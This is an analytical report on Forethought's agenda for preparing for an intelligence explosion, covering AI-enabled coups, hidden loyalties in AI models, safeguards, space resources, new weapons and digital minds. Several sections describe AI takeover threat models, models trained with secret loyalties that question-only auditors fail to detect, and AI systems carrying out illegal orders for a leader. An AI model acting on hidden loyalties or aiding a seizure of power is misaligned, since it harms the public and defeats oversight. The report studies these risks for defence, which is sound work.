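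Forethought supports its claim that solving alignment is not enough with a list of grand challenges, its term for developments that force important and hard-to-reverse decisions. For a development to qualify, how people handle it must change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between painless extinction and the best outcome that perfectly moral people could produce together. This definition covers more than threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and would include a tyranny that permanently took 1% of all resources.

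The first of the list's ten entries is AI takeover. Another is highly destructive technologies, including new bioweapons, drone swarms, much larger nuclear arsenals and atom-by-atom manufacturing. Some mechanisms could concentrate power in one country, company or person, and others could lock in a regime's values. AI agents and digital minds raise questions of legal responsibility, welfare and rights. Space governance concerns who may claim resources beyond Earth. New competitive pressures could reward recklessness and blackmail or push people to gradually hand control to AI. Epistemic disruption is damage to a society's ability to reason, for instance through mass persuasion, though AI could also improve reasoning. Abundance is on the list because societies could waste it or share it badly. The last entry is "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody has yet imagined.

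### Reasons to act before superintelligence

Some challenges will come before AI can help with them. AI may be able to mislead the public before it can protect public debate. A small group could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped would restore the balance. This is the most direct answer to the "all or nothing" view, because an AI could be aligned and still obey the group that seized power.

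Precedents matter because early rules may last. Governments are already negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, but this is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, since few countries have had much to gain from breaking it. Countries would have more reason to break rules on asteroid mining once asteroids were worth more than whole economies.

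Time lags are a stronger reason why solving alignment is not enough. Treaties and institutions take years to set up, and superintelligence might not speed this up much if humans still have to agree. Leaders also need time to learn. Politicians and chief executives serve for years, so whoever is in office when an intelligence explosion begins may still be there when it ends. It therefore matters now whether voters and company boards choose responsible people.

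Some bargains are possible only behind a "veil of ignorance", while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

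Whether governments would agree in advance to share power depends on how they value it. Suppose a government values a share x at √x, so that each extra bit of power counts for less. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth 0.45, compared with 0.2 for a 20% chance of everything. A government that puts its chance of winning at p will accept any guaranteed share above p². If two governments each put their own chances at 70%, each needs 49%, and a deal is just possible. If each puts them at 80%, each needs 64%, and no deal is possible. A government that values power in proportion to its share gains nothing from the certainty. A deal also requires the winner to keep its promise once it is strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope that AI can help. The same reasoning looks more promising within a country, where almost everyone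 can still agree that no small group should take over, and where courts and legislatures already exist.

Their remaining reasons concern the help that AI will give. Early work can bring that help sooner, for example if researchers collect the right training data or governments remove rules that keep officials from using the best models. Gaining a few months could mean a vast amount of extra AI labour during an explosion. Early work can also change the character of AI advice, which matters because an adviser that flatters a president will lead to different decisions from one that challenges the president's views. And it can affect whether the advice goes only to the heads of AI companies or to the public at large.

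MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some work for later. For example, a chemist who searches by hand for drug candidates today will add little if AI soon does the same work far faster. They expect nanotechnology and methods for reshaping human preferences to come late in the intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for them now. They still want a few people to become experts in them, because these technologies could affect the other challenges.

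Getting help from AI early can conflict with having more time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the intelligence explosion sooner might spread it over a longer period, because it would leave less room for sudden software gains later. But an earlier start also leaves less time to prepare, and nobody knows how much progress would set off rapid self-improvement.

### Objections and replies

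Critics who expect misaligned AI to take over see the other challenges as a distraction. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there are reasonable arguments for takeover as the default outcome without deliberate efforts to prevent it, and that there is no widely accepted solution. But they reply that it is probably a mistake to focus on a single AI issue.

Work on a problem that arises only if humans keep control has value only if AI does not take over. Raising the chance of takeover from 1% to 60% cuts the expected value of that work from 99% to 40% of what it would be with no risk of takeover, which is a large loss but no reason to abandon it. At 90%, only a tenth of the value is left. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. At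 a 10% chance of takeover, the work keeps nine-tenths of its value.

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that people can reduce the risk of takeover while still building superintelligence. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible will want to stop development, and if that succeeds, many of the other challenges won't arise. But existing AI or slightly better systems could still help a group seize power or mislead the public. The early challenges therefore matter even to people who want a halt, though the rights of advanced digital minds and the settlement of other stars matter much less to them.

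A second group of critics expects AI to make today's work insignificant. If AI will soon do the equivalent of millions of years of research, human papers on governance may matter as little as drug candidates picked by hand. The reasons for acting early answer this objection for laws, treaties and appointments, because their value lies in being in place on time. They answer it less well for research for its own sake, including much of Forethought's. To matter, such research needs to influence a decision before the explosion or help people use AI better during it.

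MacAskill and Moorhouse also defend their list against the objection that it is too speculative to guide policy. They argue that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and that much of the preparation would have little downside if it proved unnecessary. The second argument works well for training a few experts or passing rules that apply only after a trigger, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. It is weaker for digital rights, which they admit could make AI takeover easier. They also stress that people in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the next century's challenges, which is a reason to favour better decision-making in general over detailed plans for particular entries on their own list.

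### How the agenda has developed

At its launch Forethought planned work in two areas: preparing for an intelligence explosion and "achieving a near-best future". It thought the quality of the future might matter even more than avoiding catastrophe. Two wealthy donors paid for roughly its first two years, and by late 2025 it was seeking another $3.9 million. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) budgets $4.1 million to $5.1 million for 2026, with the equivalent of 13 to 16 full-time staff. The planned work covers AI character, AI-enabled coups, better futures, deals with AI systems and space governance. Forethought says on its *Donate* page that its research has already informed AI companies' plans.

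AI character has since become the most prominent topic. It means the traits that developers want a model to have, many of which they describe in a public "model spec". MacAskill and Moorhouse had already asked how sure an AI told to obey both the American constitution and the president must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from March 2026, ranks an independent organisation to test AI character first among eight proposals. The evaluators would check whether models behave as their developers promise, including in long conversations and when several AI systems interact. This focus on character follows from the argument about deferral, since people who hand more decisions to AI depend more on its character.

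Another of the eight proposals returns to alignment. A misaligned AI might be very capable but still too weak to take over. An independent broker could offer it money or computing power in exchange for revealing its misalignment and helping with safety research before developers build a stronger successor. The broker would never lie to AI systems, would hold payments in escrow, and would build a reputation by honouring small deals first. No one yet knows whether a misaligned AI would believe such an offer, so Forethought proposes testing this with deliberately misaligned models.

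The project list also includes a coalition of machine learning researchers who would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed red lines. Companies need these researchers now but will need them much less once AI does their work, so this opportunity clearly closes early. Forethought was also funding a six-month fellowship on space governance, but said it was much less confident that the subject was important yet, because space might matter only late in an explosion.

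MacAskill's own priorities are similar. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he sets aside AI takeover and engineered pandemics, and lists preventing autocracy, governing superintelligence projects, deep space, AI character, AI rights and AI for better reasoning. Between April and October 2026, Forethought published work on most of these topics, as well as a plan for middle powers and a draft honesty policy for dealing with AI systems. In October it also revisited its earlier estimate of the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion.

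Forethought continues to debate deferral. Its *Follow our research* page lists a July 2026 podcast episode on whether large donors should save their money for the intelligence explosion, and a September episode on whether humans should hand their most important decisions to AI.

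## AI-enabled coups as a research priority

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most direct objection to leaving everything to superintelligence was that a small group might seize power first and then control the superintelligence. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes that case at length. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt it.

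Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, so a ruler needs the cooperation of many people. If AI could do all these jobs, the ruler would no longer need that cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their effect, and the ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped.

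The argument requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Nothing available in April 2025 came close, though many researchers and executives thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The argument does not depend on alignment succeeding. Developers who can align AI can align it to one person, and if alignment fails without anyone noticing, a would-be ruler may stage a coup with AI systems that later take power for themselves.

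### The three risk factors

One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since many people will press for AI that follows the law. It worries more about leaders with real authority and a plausible reason to demand obedience. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that current American law might allow the military to program robots to just follow the commander-in-chief.

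AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought considers company executives the most likely beneficiaries, because they have great power over how their companies develop AI and few people would be left to notice once AI had replaced the engineers. A hidden loyalty in a company's internal systems could pass to the models those systems help to build, and a government that inspected only the finished product might not detect it.

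In 2025 Forethought judged that deceptive behaviour in AI was still basic and easy to discover. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, has since reported that small demonstrations of hidden loyalty can already be trained into models that anyone can download. Auditors who can only question such a model and read its answers fail to detect the loyalty. In the paper's other, weaker example, a widely used model, Grok 4, regularly looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Its developer, xAI, said it had not intended this. Both examples are far more limited than a hidden loyalty that could spread through an army.

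Exclusive access to the strongest AI would be dangerous even if armies and ministries never used AI widely. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation could leave fewer leading projects. Within each project, secrecy rules could restrict the best models to a few people, and automation could replace the researchers who now use them daily. In the extreme case, one person would direct millions of superintelligent systems. Outsiders might not know, because in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

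These risk factors reinforce each other. For example, an auditor with weaker AI than the company it inspects may be unable to find what the company has hidden. A president with the best AI adviser could use its expert help to persuade an army to adopt obedient robots.

### Which parts depend on a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff matters most for the risk that a few people will have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI automates research, a lead of a few months means a much larger gap in capability. An ordinary release schedule would then give a few insiders a great advantage over everyone else, including the officials who are supposed to supervise them.

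The scenario of a secretly built private army depends even more on speed. Raising an army today takes many people and a long time, so others notice and stop it. Forethought's scenario requires one project's AI to do much more thinking for military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It also requires robots and factories, which take far longer to multiply than software, so it is one of the less convincing routes to a coup.

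Forethought wants the rules written in advance because rapid progress could produce several dangerous capabilities at about the same time. If progress were slow, lawmakers could learn from small abuses, as they usually do.

The shortage of people overseeing automated research comes from automation, not from the speed of takeoff. A company that took twenty years to replace its researchers with AI would still end up with nobody in the laboratory to object. A fast takeoff makes the problem worse by leaving outsiders less time to notice.

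Automated armies and bureaucracies would be dangerous even if AI progressed slowly. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. Forethought also compares AI revenue to oil revenue. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to citizens because they don't need citizens' taxes, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

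*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on slow progress and involves no coup. The paper argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that reason disappears, and those who resist replacement lose out to those who don't. Hadshar has since moved some way towards this view, arguing in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes, as well as deliberate power grabs, could lead to extreme concentration of power.

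### How ordinary coups succeed and fail

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson discussed them on AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid killing each other and to be on the winning side, so a military coup succeeds when the armed forces come to believe that it already has. This is why plotters have so often seized radio stations, and why a small part of an army can prevail even when most of it would have preferred the old government.

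Davidson concludes that hidden loyalties in a tenth of an automated force might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An apparently cautious instruction for AI systems to stay out of politics could therefore be unsafe. But in Singh's theory, human soldiers change sides partly based on what they expect other soldiers to do. AI systems that refused illegal orders whatever other units did would be harder to win over this way. Automation could make military coups harder or easier, depending on how governments and developers design the systems.

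Plotters also need society to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. With sufficiently advanced AI, the plotters could replace people who refused to work for them.

In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but this kind of erosion less well. Davidson therefore thinks AI first makes executive coups more plausible. A leader with better AI could outmanoeuvre the opposition and replace officials who have scruples. Automated forces might later supply the military help that American soldiers,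 who are strongly loyal to the constitution, would probably refuse.

Some political scientists doubt that AI can easily free rulers from their dependence on other people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article by Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Autocrats have usually chosen loyal subordinates over able ones, because able ones are more dangerous, and have governed badly as a result. AI seems to offer them a capable state without the risk of betrayal. But engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guards who eventually sold the throne. The engineers could delay a warning or change what the ruler sees without anyone in the palace noticing.

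When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by offering deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Bureaucrats can resist automation too. A Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from foreign companies, and another government can order those companies to cut off access.

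This objection is strong when applied to a dictator who buys AI in the next few years. But it assumes that AI will still need human engineers, which Gunitsky limits to the "foreseeable future", and that assumption fails in an intelligence explosion. Even while it holds, the engineers and their employers gain the power that the ruler loses. An engineer who secretly controls what a president sees is close to what Forethought fears from hidden loyalties, so the objection is less reassuring about AI companies than about dictators.

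Other scholars point out that AI can weaken autocrats as well as strengthen them. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as an instrument of control. This research concerns AI that both sides can use. It gives good reason to doubt that slow progress automatically favours tyrants, but it offers little evidence about a group whose AI is far better than everyone else's.

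### The proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguard, each requiring action from both developers and governments:

| Safeguard | What developers would do | What governments would do | Open research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against helping a coup | Put them in model specs and government contracts, including a duty to follow the law | Forbid partisan use of government AI and divide command of military AI among several people | What should an AI do when authorities disagree about the law? |
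| Technical enforcement | Test refusals, audit models for hidden loyalties, and secure systems even against senior executives | Make these measures a condition of purchase or a legal duty | Can auditors find what a more advanced developer has hidden? |
| More people able to intervene | Share capabilities and information with staff, auditors and legislators from all major parties | Strengthen oversight, protect whistleblowers and buy from several suppliers | Which capabilities can companies share safely? |

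If an AI has a duty to follow the law, someone must decide what the law means in a crisis. Forethought considers three answers and finds a problem with each. If the AI follows what the writers of its rules intended, those writers gain too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup, because even a supreme court is restrained by other people's willingness to ignore absurd demands. If it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's best advice is to put enormous effort into testing models and their rules on strange and controversial cases. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should have the authority to interpret the law.

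For military AI, the paper suggests that senior officers should command large groups of autonomous weapons only through human subordinates, or only with the approval of several people. More tentatively, it proposes that autonomous weapons should never fire on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers, who can refuse orders, could deal with a domestic rebellion.

Audits depend on access, and Forethought wants outside auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and records of its development. The ICML paper on secret loyalties proposes a five-part research programme. Researchers would build test models with known loyalties, measure whether existing defences detect them, establish which kinds of attack are realistic, protect the monitoring systems from tampering, and look for ways to find and remove a loyalty in a finished model. The paper argues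 that because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, defenders have something to look for, which they lack when a model becomes misaligned by accident.

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup could presumably remove many safeguards first. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as contracts, involve a second party who can object. It also thinks that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. Safeguards that slow down ordinary work are the easiest to abolish, so research on reducing that slowdown is valuable in itself.

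### How this risk compares with AI takeover

The best available estimates of this risk are guesses. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. The figure combines personal judgment with a simple model, and its ranges are wide. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

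Whether this deserves as much attention as AI takeover depends partly on how bad it would be. Let t be the chance of AI takeover, and let d be how bad rule by a tiny group would be, with AI takeover set at 1. If people solve alignment in every case where AI does not take over, the expected losses are t for AI takeover and 0.23 × (1 − t) × d for rule by a tiny group. They are equal when

d = t / (0.23 × (1 − t))

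If the chance of AI takeover is 10%, rule by a tiny group matters as much as AI takeover if it is about half as bad. If the chance is 20%, rule by a tiny group would have to be slightly worse than AI takeover to matter as much. If the chance is 5%, being less than a quarter as bad would be enough.

People disagree widely about d. A human ruler would probably share some values with other humans and might well let them live in comfort. But a ruler who needs nobody has little reason to restrain any cruelty, and Forethought warns of atrocities, worldwide domination by whichever country leads in AI, and regimes that could last indefinitely. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a less dramatic harm. If fewer people hold power, fewer value systems will probably shape the future, which leaves less room for deals between people who care about different things. The paper also recognises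 that moral diversity has drawbacks, so a small d is not unreasonable.

Priorities also depend on how many people already work on a problem. In its profile *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on AI-driven concentration of power, and even fewer who do so full time. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, supported the subject early by employing Davidson and Finnveden while they did most of their research. Because the field is so small, one more researcher may achieve more here than in alignment, even if they consider AI takeover the larger danger.

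### Whether the safeguards would create other dangers

Sharing powerful AI more widely could put it in the hands of terrorists or hostile states. Forethought accepts this and recommends different access for each capability. The public should usually get AI that is good at strategy. People who defend critical systems should get hacking capabilities first. Companies should share AI research capabilities with employees and auditors. Military capabilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them. This is a good alternative to both secrecy and full release, because giving a parliamentary committee or an auditor access helps terrorists very little. But it gives spies more places to steal from, and agencies under one president may not be independent of each other.

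Keeping several rival projects could also make them race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually made disaster more likely. Forethought concedes that a single national project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect its models better. It would still avoid one unless other risks make it necessary, because a lone project leaves nobody else with the skill to check its work. If a government does centralise, Forethought suggests letting several organisations sell access to the systems the project trains. This would reduce exclusive access but wouldn't help against hidden loyalties, since every seller would offer the same model. The choice between one project and several therefore depends on whether a careless race or a seizure of power seems the greater risk.

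### Adoption by AI companies and a first test

Some AI companies have adopted rules or principles close to Forethought's, though this doesn't show that its report persuaded them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But it covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company told *Time* magazine that models for the American military would not necessarily receive the same training. Military models may therefore lack the rule, although Forethought considers it most important there.

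OpenAI's commitments are more general. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". The company's new principles also reject the concentration of power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but neither statement sets a rule about coups.

Contract terms faced a harder test in February 2026, when the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow uses in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously applied only to foreign adversaries. According to Abiri, the military still kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

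The courts disagreed about the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

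Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. Nobody was attempting a coup, and the August ruling shows that a court could still overrule the government. But the case weakens one of Forethought's reasons for optimism, which was that a government cannot change contracts alone. Here the government left the terms as they were and punished Anthropic for insisting on them, at a cost the company puts in the billions of dollars. Few companies will accept such losses if their competitors offer the same service without restrictions.

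The appeals court's reasoning also poses a problem for Forethought's proposals. The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. AI that refuses illegal orders could look equally unreliable to a commander who believes the order is legal. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle such questions. If most of the risk involves heads of government, as nonplus claims, then legislatures and courts would have to write and enforce the rules, because otherwise the executive branch would be supervising itself.

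## Space resources, new weapons, digital minds and lock-in

A country or company with a short lead in AI could gain lasting power without seizing a government or attacking anyone. It could outgrow everyone else and then claim resources that nobody yet owns. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this among the challenges they call alarmingly neglected, along with new weapons, the treatment of digital minds and the danger that one set of values becomes permanent. An intelligence explosion could require practical decisions about all four within a few years, even though they sound remote.

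### How a temporary lead could become permanent

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger with a toy model in which growth keeps accelerating. Output at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead of the follower on the same curve. The ratio between them is

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

Under ordinary exponential growth, output is e^(gt), where g is a constant growth rate. The ratio is then e^(g(t+1)) / e^(gt) = e^g, which never changes. With g set at 1, the two cases start level and soon separate:

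| Time (t) | Leader's output relative to the follower's, accelerating growth | The same, ordinary exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,097 | 2.7 |

The leader stays one unit of time ahead in both cases. Under accelerating growth, the ratio widens because the growth rate keeps rising. Unequal growth rates also widen the ratio, even without acceleration. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be about nine times its starting value, since (2.5/2)^10 is about 9.3.

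The toy model lets growth continue forever and assumes that the follower cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has invented. Real growth would eventually reach a ceiling. The follower would get there one unit of time after the leader, and the lead would vanish. But if there are unowned resources, the leader could claim the ones the follower needs to catch up while it is still ahead.

Heat is one limit on energy use on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if nuclear fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, the planet would warm by about 25°C. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as that sunlight provides, so energy use would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach that level. That would take about 430 years at 2% a year, but only about 12 if energy use doubled every year. Industry would then have a strong reason to move into space, where far more energy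 is available, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the growth of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. Later Russian governments inherited the land. In space, the first to arrive would also have a physical advantage, since later arrivals would have to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity.

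The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes toward other stars at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse think defence is likely to be easier, but they know of no standard analysis of the question, so this is one of the weaker steps in their argument.

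### What space law leaves open

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It does not settle whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the metal, and governments still disagree about this. Any party can leave the treaty on one year's notice, so a country that expected to dominate space could free itself from the treaty's limits by withdrawing. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, argues that activity in space is outpacing the rules, while the international cooperation needed to update them has withered.

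The next chance to update them may be UNISPACE IV, a proposed United Nations conference on space. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of new space agreements by about 2027 rests mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* lists space traffic, coordination on the Moon, debris and space resources as themes. It proposes a meeting of up to ten days in July 2027 but leaves the place and exact dates undecided. According to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*, delegates were still holding informal consultations about the conference in June 2026.

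The last such conference, in 1999, produced a declaration with 33 recommendations, according to UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper*. A similar declaration in 2027 could establish norms for mining the Moon or asteroids, but it would not be binding. None of the four themes concerns travel to other stars.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose rules that would take effect only if they were needed. For example, countries might need UN approval to use off-world resources once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The second trigger may come too late. If the space economy doubled every six months, it would grow from 1% of Earth's present economy to 100% in a little over three years, less time than many treaties take to negotiate. A separate rule would allow missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse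 hope nobody would object to this rule, because hardly anyone in space law is working on such missions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also favours delaying big decisions about space.

Enforcement is the main difficulty, because the country best able to grab resources is also the one others are least able to punish. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a clear violation would give other countries a reason to intervene while they still could. That works only if those countries notice early and the leader is not yet far ahead. The 80,000 Hours profile *Space governance* says early work could improve the long-run future, but that the path to making a real difference is much less clear than in 80,000 Hours' top recommended areas.

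### The space plan in AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence, goes further and considers how to divide the universe. Its space plan is in a supplement labelled "Speculative Analysis". Everyone would receive a claim on cosmic resources and could sell it, perhaps after a waiting period. Slavery and torture would be illegal everywhere. One option is to release resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, so dividing them equally among today's 8 billion people would give each person more than one.

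*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects to letting people sell their claims to space resources. With AI and advanced medicine, more resources would mean a longer life, so an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. If claims were tradable, people who were rich when AGI arrived could buy up everyone else's. Russia gave its citizens tradable shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Citizens mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The post proposes making the claims impossible to sell, or leaving distant regions for later generations to allocate.

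A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that the rich could buy up so much, because all the money on Earth might persuade only a small minority to sell. But the Russian case suggests that people may accept very low prices for something they don't know how to use. *On Owning Galaxies* makes the more basic criticism that expecting property rights to survive such a transition at all shows a lack of imagination.

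Rules between stars would be hard to enforce because news travels no faster than light. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, one party to a bargain keeps its side for two million years before learning that the other cheated. The paper develops a suggestion from the AI 2040 supplement and proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe. This could protect settlers from slavery and theft, but whoever wrote the rules for the first probes would set them for every settled star.

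### New weapons

New weapons could come early in an intelligence explosion, well before competition in space. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, after the invention and mass production of nuclear weapons. Automated research could speed up the invention of new weapons, and robot factories could speed up their production. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years.

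The risk depends partly on whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending. If it does, technical progress makes everyone less safe, even when nobody wants a war, and gives reckless groups an advantage. A government that values its citizens' lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy the world, but a group that doesn't care about its own survival can, and it may get its way through blackmail.

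Defensive technology can be dangerous too, because nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to retaliate. Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear weapons and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The remaining 100 may be enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker builds a defence that stops 95% of those, only five would get through. A country that sees such a defence coming may feel pressure to strike first, while its weapons can still get through. Its engineers would normally have years to respond, but not if a rival's three-month lead contained years of military progress.

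MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to speed up protective technologies, such as systems that detect new pathogens, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and stocks of protective equipment. These take years to put in place, so there is good reason to begin before the danger is clear. AI might also make arms control easier. Countries could agree to restrict their automated forces in ways others could check, or let a jointly trusted AI enforce a treaty.

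Other recent proposals focus on the AI systems that might invent the weapons. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence in which countries would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. AI 2040 has a related arrangement, in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. It also confines AI-driven industrial growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Weapons in space are a further concern. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, covers AI and space security.

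Weapons that nobody has imagined are hard to regulate. A diplomat in 1925 could not have drafted a nuclear treaty, because physicists had not yet discovered fission. Even treaties on familiar weapons can lapse. New START, the last limit on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. These problems favour general defences and broad monitoring over bans on particular devices. But monitoring on that scale would also help a government find and suppress its opponents.

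### Digital minds

Negotiators can at least build on the Outer Space Treaty, but no comparable law covers AI systems that might be able to suffer. Scientists don't agree on what makes a being conscious, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them have experiences.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to distort the evidence about AI consciousness in both directions. Customers will want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, so companies will build them, whether or not the AI feels anything. But a company that owns AI workers has reason to train them to deny being conscious or to say that they enjoy serving. What an AI says about its experience may therefore mostly reflect its training.

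One possible mistake is to neglect digital minds that matter morally, as people have neglected chickens. Farmers breed chickens that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, and kill more than 70 billion a year for meat. Digital minds could far outnumber these chickens. The opposite mistake is to grant rights to systems that feel nothing, which could restrict how developers keep AI under control and shift power away from humans for no benefit.

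How sure people should be before granting a protection depends on what each mistake would cost. Let b be the harm of denying it to an AI that deserves it, c the harm of granting it to one that doesn't, and p the chance that the AI deserves it. Granting the protection does less expected harm if

p > c / (b + c)

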